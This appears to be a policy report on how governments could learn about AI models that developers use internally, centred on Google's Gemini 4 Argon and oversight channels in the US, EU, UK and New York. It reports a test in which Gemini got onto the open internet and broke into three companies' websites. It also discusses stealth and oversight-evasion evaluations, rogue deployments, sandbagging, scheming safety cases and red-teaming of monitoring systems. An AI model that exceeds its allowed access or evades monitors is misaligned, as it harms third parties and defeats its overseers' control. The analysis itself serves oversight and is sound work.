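One leaked detail seems to concern internal use. Fortune (2026) cited a report that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company might have to stop or reduce its own use of a model while the government examined it. But the phrase might refer to government employees, because the order says government access should be subject to "insider-risk" requirements.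 Even if Fortune is right, the limit would last a month at most, and employees might have been using the model freely for half a year before that.

The framework could also affect which other governments hear about a model. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether a foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" with early access. If the framework restricts sharing, a US review of a Google model might delay a British review.

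### How voluntary the review is

The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that Trump would have needed authority from Congress to impose such a system lawfully, either through an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one.

Developers may still feel they have little choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, and that this removed the models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

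Google must have noticed this. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that it voluntarily gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. But this kind of pressure works because companies want to release their models. If Google wants to use a model only internally, the government has no launch to delay. The pressure might even lead a company to keep a model internal for longer, since the government is least likely to interfere then.

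Export controls could in principle apply to an unreleased model too, but the government would have to know about the model first. Google DeepMind is based in London, and sending controlled weights there from the United States would be an export.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House, along with leaders of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. News reports call it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published the two-page text on his social media site.

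*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should then receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

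Google has promised to monitor for dangerous capabilities "during training and deployment". If it keeps the promise, it should at least be watching every frontier model it trains, including those it hasn't released. This is better than the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets no deadline for fully assessing a model that stays inside the company.

The reports go to the board, not to a government. A Google model could reach a critical capability level, and the monitoring team, the auditor and the board committee could all do their jobs without any government official learning of it. The auditor would come from outside Google, but its task is to judge whether Google's controls work, and the accord doesn't appear to require it to publish anything.

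Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The committee or the overseer could tell the government about internal models, but only if they can see the companies' reports, and it is unclear whether they can.

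Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Google's promises could become legally binding sooner, because California's SB 53 would require Google to keep them if it wrote them into its Frontier Safety Framework.

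### The 2023 order and the future of state laws

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that didn't depend on a release. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. They had to tell the government about the model's training, the security of its weights and the results of its safety tests. Google would therefore have had to report on a model that large whether or not it planned to sell it.

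Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's requirements small compared with what Trump has assembled. That is fair as a judgment about government control over releases, but for models that companies never release, Biden's order covered more and was compulsory.

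State laws are now the main compulsory rules on internal use in the United States, but the Trump administration wants to override some of them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, his administration sent Congress a legislative framework that called for overriding burdensome state AI laws. The framework had not become law by the time of the June order, according to the specialist in CPO Magazine. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of September.

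If Congress overrode SB 53 with a federal law modelled on the September accord, companies would have to report to their own boards, so governments could hear less about internal models than they do now. A law modelled on Biden's order would let governments hear more.

### The European Union

The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI developers than California does, but it isn't clear that they cover a model used only inside the company. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

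Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission could hear about a new Gemini model while Google was still training it, much earlier than through any other notice Google has to give. But the Commission would learn little about danger from this notice, because the requirement to give it depends on the amount of computing power. Google would have to show that the model was large, but would not have to show that anyone had tested whether it could help make a weapon.

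The Act's duties apply to developers that place their models on the EU market. One recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

The exemption leaves room for argument. If Google used an unreleased model to rank search results in Europe, the exemption would almost certainly not apply. If engineers used it to maintain the code for Google Search, Google could say that the product would still work without the model, though this becomes less convincing as the model writes more of the code. If researchers used it only to design experiments for the next Gemini, the use would probably be exempt. Unfortunately, this use is the most likely to take a model to Google's ML R&D levels.

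The Act could cover a more capable checkpoint of a Gemini model that has already been released, even while only employees use the new checkpoint. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat what a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, much as Google counts checkpoints from one training run as one model. The Act wouldn't cover a model from a new training run unless Google planned to release it.

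Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Google signed the whole code, including its chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their safety frameworks and a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report covers the developer's risk assessment, test results and safeguards, and how the developer has used the model, including to develop or check other models.

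The report could tell the AI Office quite a lot about Google's internal use of a model, but it usually isn't due until the model goes on the market. Officials might learn in October, for example, that Google's researchers had relied on a model since April. The public would learn less, since signatories publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code is much stricter about stolen models than California's SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, including the theft of its weights or a model copying itself out of the company. SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury. But the EU rule has the same weakness as the rest of the code, because Google could argue that it doesn't cover a model that was never going to be put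 on the market.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, 3% would be more than $10 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If an official suspected that Google was hiding something about a released model, the Commission would have plenty of ways to find out, but if the model were internal, Google's lawyers would probably begin by disputing that the Act applied.

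### The United Kingdom and the Seoul commitments

The British government has no special right to know what Google DeepMind's models can do, even though the company has its headquarters in London. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on agreements with developers for access. Google has worked with the institute for years and gave it early access to Gemini 3 Pro. In December 2025, the two signed a research agreement under which Google would share access to its models, data and ideas.

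This could be a good way for a government to hear about an internal model, because research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't have to wait for a product. The institute's staff would also understand what they were seeing. But Google decides which models to share and when. If it didn't mention a model, the institute might not know the model existed and would have no legal means of asking for it.

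Google and 15 other companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the agreement, they should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

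The Seoul commitments aren't limited to released models, so in principle they cover Google's internal use. They are the closest international equivalent to Google's clause on telling governments, and they also let Google decide what is appropriate. They refer to "home governments", which for Google presumably means the United States government, so they don't promise to tell other governments, such as Britain's or France's, anything.

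When Google was late to publish its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that millions of people could use, critics accused the company of breaking its international commitments. Critics would find it much harder to make that accusation about a model that nobody outside Google knew existed.

### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

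New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has happened, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience questioning large companies about confidential documents than an emergency office does.

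New York also appears to have adopted California's approach to internal use, including confidential summaries of any assessments a developer makes. If so, its summaries will have the same gap as California's. A second recipient would still help a little, because two offices can notice different omissions and Google would take a greater risk if it told them different things.

Illinois could become a third recipient. Whether it learns anything new will depend mostly on whether its rules require an assessment of internal models or just another copy of the same short summary.

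### The channels compared

The table leaves out Illinois and sets the other arrangements side by side.

| Channel | Trigger | What the government gets | Binding on Google? | Is a never-released model covered? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Google submits a model, normally before release | Access to the model | No law requires it | Unclear | What Google or CAISI chooses to publish |
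| White House framework | Google asks whether a model is covered, or plans to release one | Access for up to 30 days before release | No | Google can ask about it, but the access period never starts | Neither the framework nor its thresholds |
| September accord | Training or deploying a frontier model | No reports, as far as is known | No | Yes | The text of the accord |
| EU notification | Training above 10^25 operations | Notice of the model and evidence of its size | Yes | Probably not, if its use is purely internal | A list of such models, minus trade secrets |
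| EU code of practice | Placing a model on the market, or a serious incident | Safety framework, Model Report, incident reports | The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law | Probably not, if its use is purely internal | Summaries, where needed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Google agrees to share a model | Access to the model | No | Only if Google offers it | What the two choose to publish |
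| Seoul commitments | No fixed event | More detail than the public gets, "as appropriate" | No | Yes, in principle | A general account of Google's safety practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | An incident or, apparently, an assessment of internal use | Incident reports and apparently summaries | Yes, from January 2027 | Apparently yes | Probably little about individual models |

Most of the binding federal and European rules have ended or apply only to models placed on the market, and the promises that clearly cover internal models are voluntary. California is already an exception, and New York may soon be one.

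### If a model makes a dangerous discovery

Google might learn of some dangers from a model's discoveries rather than its test scores. For example, a Google model available only to employees might find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments would want to know quickly so that they could start replacing the affected systems before anyone else found it.

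No channel in the table would clearly require Google to tell them. CAISI might find the weakness itself, but only if Google had given it the model. Google could ask the NSA whether the White House framework covered the model, though it wouldn't have to. Asking would at least draw the model to the attention of an agency that knows a lot about cryptography.

Google's clause on telling governments might not apply either. Google would first have to conclude that the model had reached the cyber critical level and that the risk was unmitigated. It could argue that keeping the method secret was enough mitigation.

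A big advantage of requiring notice of such discoveries would be that a broken algorithm is much harder to explain away than a benchmark score. But the rule would work only for dangers that produce a discovery. A model that was speeding up AI research or getting better at evading its monitors might never produce anything so definite for Google to report.

Google doesn't appear to have told the public about any dangerous discovery by a model that only its employees could use. It may have had none to report, or it may have told a government in confidence.

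## What Google published about Gemini 4 Argon, and when

Gemini 4 Argon is the best test so far of how these channels work, because Google concluded that the model might have reached two critical capability levels (CCLs). Google's employees had access to the model before the company announced it on 30 September 2026. The company published its findings about dangerous capabilities on 13 October.

### From announcement to release

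On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu presented Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Google's chief executive had signed the White House safety accord the day before. The first outside users were security specialists whom Google had vetted. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they would get access through Google's Fairwind Program.

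These specialists received a less restricted model than the public later did. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that their version had no cyber guardrails, which make a model refuse requests that could help an attacker. Defenders often need to make such requests, because looking for a flaw to fix is much like looking for one to exploit.

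Google also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, as NDTV reported at the time. The start date is unclear. The White House framework allows up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, so officials could have had Argon from about 31 August or received it only a day or two before the announcement.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The same day, it published a model card, a long safety report and a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to timestamps on Google's site, the safety post appeared two hours after the release announcement.

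| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew about the model | Who knew what Google had found about its capability levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 September | Google trained and tested Argon | Some employees, probably some outside testers, possibly the US government | Google's own assessors; unclear for anyone else |
| 30 September | Google announced Argon and limited it to vetted defenders | The public | Google; unclear for the government and the defenders |
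| 13 October | Google released Argon generally, with a model card and a safety report | The public | The public |

For 13 days, the public knew that Google was holding back a powerful model but did not have the report explaining how dangerous Google thought it might be.

### What Google found

Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical levels for biological threats and cyber attacks. It had used the same wording for earlier models, and evidently still uses it, although version 3.1 of its framework doesn't mention it.

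Argon solved all 12 of Google's simulated end-to-end cyberattacks, which require a model to complete a whole attack rather than isolated steps. The previous generation solved 5.

Google defines the cyber level by how much harm a model would add in the world. That depends partly on who uses the model, what other tools they have and how well their targets defend themselves, so a perfect score doesn't by itself prove that a model has reached the level. A simulation may also be easier than a real company's network, where people are watching for intruders. "Could not rule out" is therefore a defensible conclusion, though a cautious reader might assume that the model has reached the level.

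The perfect score also makes the test less useful for the next model. If Google is already using a stronger successor internally, that model will presumably solve all 12 attacks too, and Google will need harder tests to tell how much more dangerous it is. Outsiders who judged the hacking abilities of Google's models in September by the ones it had released would have been a generation behind.

Argon also passed 14 of 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness, which test whether a model can understand its own circumstances and get around oversight. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 15 such challenges in 2025, so this may well be the same set. This result matters more than the other two for internal use, because a model with these abilities could cause trouble inside Google even without a malicious user.

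Passing the challenges shows that a model can do these things when asked, but not that it would do them unprompted. Google seems to have taken this difference seriously, since its report assessed the stealth level separately from Argon's alignment. The report also assessed the overall risk of losing control and included a section on the assumptions behind that assessment. Still, Argon scored 14 out of 15, so it would be hard to argue that it was clearly below the stealth and situational awareness level.

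Google made safety cases for Argon, arguing that its safeguards had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For misuse, it tested whether the safeguards covered the dangerous requests they were meant to catch, and how well they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). It ran these tests for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm.

That evidence mainly supports releasing Argon to the public. It is less relevant to the defenders, who used the model without cyber guardrails, so the argument for giving them access had to depend largely on Google's vetting. It may also be less relevant to employees, because developers normally finish a model's safeguards late in development, and employees may have used versions without them. For those versions, Google would have relied on background checks and access restrictions.

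### What Google must have known by 30 September

Google probably reached its main conclusions before it announced the model. Its framework requires a full assessment before the first external deployment, and giving Argon to the defenders was an external deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it reviews safety cases "prior to external launches" when a model has reached a relevant critical level.

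The framework's exemption for low-risk external deployments might have let Google give Argon to the defenders without a finding. Google restricted the Fairwind release to people it had vetted. But it would be odd to call this access low-risk when the model might have reached the cyber level and had its cyber guardrails removed. Google had also announced the release publicly, so it was not very private.

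If Google did finish its assessment first, it held the findings for at least 13 days before publishing them. This is a short delay for a safety report of more than 90 pages, and Google might reasonably have wanted to complete its safeguards before disclosing what the model could do. But the length of the delay depended on Google's release plans. If it had kept Argon restricted to defenders until Christmas, it could have withheld the report until then too, unless the law required it sooner.

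California's SB 53 may have required some of it sooner. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and outside access is exempt only if its main purpose is development or evaluation. The defenders received Argon to find and fix flaws in software, which sounds much more like use than evaluation. On this reading, Google owed the public a transparency report as soon as the first defender got access.

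Google could say that the programme was mainly a trial of the model, or that it had already published the required facts elsewhere. Google DeepMind's index gives only the latest date for each model card, so an earlier version of Argon's card might have existed. It is also unclear from the announcement's phrase "rolling out soon" when the first defender got access. But if Google argues that access for vetted users isn't deployment, that reading would let a company keep a model in a restricted programme for a year without publishing a transparency report.

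### Use inside Google before the announcement

The launch publicity is the best evidence of how people used Argon before 30 September. According to Kovacs, Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Someone must therefore have run Argon on real software before the announcement, most likely a Google employee but possibly an outside partner with early access.

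This is a small but real example of a model making a dangerous discovery before its release. An attacker who knew about a serious flaw in hospital software could use it to hurt people. Google told the public about the discovery when it announced a product, and it is unclear whether it had told any government earlier. It presumably told the software's makers, since finding a flaw does little to help defenders until someone fixes it.

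In its safety report, Google found that some components of AI research were becoming automated but that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. These findings must rest on how Google's own researchers worked, so AI models were doing part of Google's AI research by October.

It is harder to say how much of that work Argon did, because both findings are about AI R&D in general and Google's researchers would also have been using older models. The date employees started using Argon is important for interpreting the finding of no significant acceleration. If they had only had Argon for a few weeks, the finding would mostly describe its predecessors, whereas six months of use would make the finding much more reassuring about Argon.

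The evidence about that date is weak. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that the release followed "months of delays" and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. If the delays came after the main training run, employees could have been using some version of Argon since the summer or earlier, but if training itself was late, they might have had it only briefly.

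In Google DeepMind's index of model cards, the last card for a Pro model, Google's more capable line, is dated 19 February 2026, nearly eight months before Argon's. Google released several models in its cheaper Flash line in the meantime. The public can't tell from this whether Google had nothing better during those months or had a better model that it was using internally.

The table sorts the main points by how well Google's publications and the news reports support them. "Stated" means Google reported the point directly, "inferable" means it follows from something Google reported or was required to do, and "unclear" means these sources don't settle it.

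| Question about use before 30 September | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did employees use Argon at all? | Inferable, almost certain | Google had to test the model before giving it to outsiders |
| When did they start? | Unclear | The reported delays fit both early and late dates |
| Did anyone use it for security research? | Inferable | It had already found the flaw in hospital software |
| Was AI automating parts of Google's AI research? | Stated, as of October | Google found that some components were becoming automated |
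| Was Argon doing that work? | Unclear | The finding is about AI research in general |
| Had AI research sped up significantly from end to end? | Stated, as of October | Google found that it had not |
| Did Google monitor the model's work inside the company? | Partly inferable | The safety report has a section on AI control, under the heading "Monitoring and Prevention" |
| Did Google review high-risk internal uses in advance? | Inferable only on certain conditions | The framework requires a review if the model has reached the stealth level or an ML R&D level |
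| How many employees had access, and with what permissions? | Unclear | Neither the framework nor SB 53 requires Google to publish this |

AI control measures are meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring an agent's actions and blocking dangerous ones. They are particularly useful for agents that work on a developer's own systems. But a section in an October report doesn't show which of these measures Google had in place when employees first used Argon.

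If Google concluded that Argon had reached the stealth level, which its score makes plausible, it would have had to review high-risk internal uses in advance, periodically assess the danger from misalignment, and send California a summary of any assessment that dealt with catastrophic risk. These duties would have begun only when Google made the finding. If employees had access to Argon in June and Google tested it for stealth in August, Google could have followed its rules without reviewing any of the uses in between.

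### Did Google have to tell a government?

Google's clause about informing governments applies only when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Argon probably never met these conditions, even though Google considered it dangerous enough to withhold from the public for a time.

Google's finding that it "could not rule out" the biological and cyber levels is weaker than the finding the clause requires. Even if Google had treated the two as equivalent, it could have pointed to some mitigation at every stage. It could have cited its view that ordinary controls deal with misuse by staff while only employees had Argon, its vetting once the defenders had access, and its safety cases once the model was on general release. Google would have had a duty to tell a government only if one of these measures was inadequate and Google recognised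 this, for example by deciding in September that the weights weren't secure enough against theft.

So if the safety cases held, the clause didn't require Google to notify any government. The US government appears to have learned about the model through a separate voluntary arrangement, since Google offered access to the model, as the White House framework calls for developers to do, whereas the clause is about sharing information. This isn't conclusive, because the clause is also a voluntary promise and Google could have been acting on it.

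Access may have been more useful to officials than a notice, because they could run their own tests, perhaps classified ones, and judge the cyber risk themselves. But testing the model wouldn't have shown them how long Google's employees had been using it, what they had connected it to or whether it had misbehaved. Google may have told officials these things too, but there is no public sign that it did.

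The stealth result would not have triggered the clause, because the clause doesn't cover tracked levels. Of Google's findings about Argon, it was probably the most relevant to the model's use inside the company. The only official body legally entitled to be told about it before release was California's emergency services office, and only if Google had written an assessment of the risk from internal use.

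### How Google reported on earlier models

Google's disclosure was much better for Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, eighteen months earlier. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, dates that model's release to 25 March 2025, when it became free for anyone to use. Google had published no safety results by then. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said this was because Google considered the model "experimental".

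A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had completed "assurance evaluations" before releasing the model and that documents were forthcoming. The delay was therefore in publishing results that Google already had.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found its information on safety testing "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments. A fuller technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the release.

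"Experimental" was a poor excuse for a model that anyone could use. The label doesn't reduce the harm a user could do with a product, though it may describe how finished the product is. It also seems to have had a lasting effect on Google's records. In its index of model cards, Google DeepMind mentions Gemini 2.0 Pro only in a footnote explaining that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

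SB 53 would make this harder to repeat with a frontier model, because Google would struggle to argue that a free public release was mainly an evaluation.

Google published more about Gemini 3 Pro, and sooner. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is dated 18 November 2025, the day of the release, and says it includes more essential information than earlier cards. That month Google also published a separate framework report covering each risk domain, with misalignment as an exploratory addition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still objected that Google hadn't named the outside organisations that tested the model.

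That report contains little information about internal use. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, which applied at the time, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments only for the ML R&D critical levels. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold for those levels, so the framework didn't require Google to review, let alone describe, its employees' use of the model.

Separate reports don't seem to have become routine straight away. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for the full results of its evaluations. The page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report after Google had added version 3.1 of the framework there, at least eight weeks after the date on Gemini 3.1 Pro's card. Google may have decided that Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't different enough to need its own report.

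### Reports depend on releases

Google published each of these documents because it was releasing a model. Some were late, and their lengths varied greatly, but in every case customers could ask where the safety report was. Journalists noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because they could see the product, but nobody can notice that a card is missing for a model they haven't heard of.

Suppose Google had decided in September to keep Argon for its own employees, either because it was too dangerous to sell or because it was too valuable to share. The test results would have been the same: 12 out of 12 simulated attacks, 14 out of 15 stealth challenges, and two critical levels Google could not rule out. But without the Fairwind release or a general release, Google would have had no established reason to publish a card or a report. With no launch, there would also have been no early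 access to offer the government. Google could still have chosen to speak about Argon, as OpenAI did about its unreleased model Astra.

For a few weeks in 2025, Google appeared to be planning safety reports that were less tied to model releases. In the first version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised additional reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". These could have covered any model Google had at the time, including those it was only using internally, although Google didn't promise that. When Google updated the card on 9 May, it left in the promise of a technical report with each model family's release but removed the sentence about regular reports from that passage.

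## What outside reviewers and employees can reveal

If Google never releases a model or volunteers information about it, the public can learn about it only from people who have seen it, mainly Google's employees and the outside reviewers it gives access to. Both groups can know a great deal, but Google has a say in what the reviewers publish, and the law protects employees only when they make certain kinds of reports.

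### Outside testers

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing for CBRN threats, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, the three misuse domains. Its assessment of the capability levels for loss of control, which include stealth and ML R&D, has no such section. Outsiders may still have contributed to that assessment. But if the headings are a fair guide, outside testing was thinnest for the dangers that matter most while only employees have access to a model.

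It is harder to find out who the testers are and what they may publish. When Google didn't name the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, Zvi argued that named testers should be able to confirm the basic facts of a company's account on the day of release, even if their full reports take longer. Google could easily allow this, but testers can't do it while they remain anonymous.

British lawmakers made a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they wrote that its first model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations", and objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that the institute and other outside testers check the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5, during development. But Google has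 also said that it gave the institute this model only after releasing it, which is too late to alert a government to a model that only employees have.

In May 2026, Gemini got onto the open internet and broke into three other companies' websites during a standard evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The public didn't hear of it until four months later. Google confirmed the details only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). A Google vice-president said that Gemini had guessed the credentials and treated the sites as within the scope of its test, according to the Journal story carried by The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Irregular had apparently set up the test badly, and Gemini reportedly took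 no information.

The hack may have done little harm, but the delay is a bad sign for this channel. It is unclear whether Google or Irregular told any government in the meantime, or whether customers could already use the model. California's incident rules probably didn't require a report, since nobody got hurt and the model doesn't seem to have deceived Google.

Outside testing also tends to happen late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outside evaluations have often used the final version of a model shortly before its general release. By then, a misaligned model might already have started running copies of itself without human knowledge (a "rogue deployment") or tried to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators who work inside a company with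 the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become one, so it has an interest in this recommendation, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### METR's access to internal models

The best evidence that an outsider has examined Google's internal models comes from METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities and misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, run from 16 February to 16 March, of the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, and to non-public information such as how the companies were using those models.

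Google's clause on telling governments doesn't cover information about internal use, so METR may have learned things about Google that Google has never promised to tell a government. METR says it partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to a Californian cybersecurity task force, but these links presumably don't entitle it to pass on what Google showed it in confidence.

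METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is alarming, but it describes the companies as a group, so a reader can't infer that Google's agents in particular had both. METR also asked a different question from Google's. METR could be worried about a model that hasn't reached any of Google's critical levels, and a model could reach the CBRN level without affecting METR's conclusion.

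The companies had some control over what METR published. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. METR added a statement that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because Google can protect its secrets while readers know whether the missing material would have affected the conclusions. But Google could presumably still keep a particular model's test results from being published.

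It is unclear whether METR saw a Google model that customers never got. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated 19 February, three days into the pilot, so Google's most capable internal model might have been that one, a later version of it or a new model. METR was studying internal use, and its access didn't have to wait for a launch. The pilot covered only one month of the year, but METR calls this its first such report, so others may follow.

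*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps that METR found in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks of deep access. METR has carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic, but Google doesn't appear to have allowed one. The spring pilot did cover monitoring, though METR had to divide its attention among four companies.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its employees, according to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. There is no sign that Google has made the same promise. The independent auditor or evaluator that Google agreed to in the White House accord could get nearly the same access, depending on whom Google hires and what it shows them.

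### An outside review of a safety case

If Google publishes its reasoning, outsiders can also check it without using the model. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried to find flaws in that argument.

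Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case. The company clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then has reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They also worked out for themselves how an internal model might cause a disaster, and wrote three counter-arguments to the company's case.

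Google argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

The reviewers' first concern was that they couldn't tell what the case covered. Google DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", without saying which teams would use the model, what they would use it for or who would supervise it. The phrase might have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The difference matters because a misaligned agent with access to Android's code could do far more damage than one that only helps with research papers. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, issued six days before the review, defines internal deployment in terms of "Google employees", which suggests the whole company,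 but it doesn't specify which employees have access.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether Google had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

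Barrett and colleagues challenged the claim that a model would need great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software change sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, the people involved had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks failed without anyone having to hide anything.

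The examples seem a good objection to relying on the kind of oversight that companies give human employees, especially for agents that can change code on live systems. Google could reply that these cases were accidents, whereas its safety case was about deliberate sabotage, and that a saboteur without much stealth would soon get caught, but catching it afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

The reviewers found the test results only moderately convincing as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the relevant abilities in Google's own tests, and weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. One reason was that Google hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Google's later Argon report has a section on deliberate underperformance in the CBRN assessment.

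Some of the criticism may be too harsh, because the reviewers judged the document as if it supported a deployment decision, and it may have been only research. They acknowledged this choice, praised Google DeepMind for publishing the document and attributed the document's gaps to the immaturity of the field. Most developers have published much less for outsiders to review.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer give its reviewers:

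- the decision that the safety case supports and the exact version of the model
- the teams with access, the tasks and degree of autonomy they allow, and the model's access to tools and networks
- the full design of the tests, the thresholds, the reasons for choosing them and any measures against sandbagging
- examples of logs, monitoring results, failures and near misses
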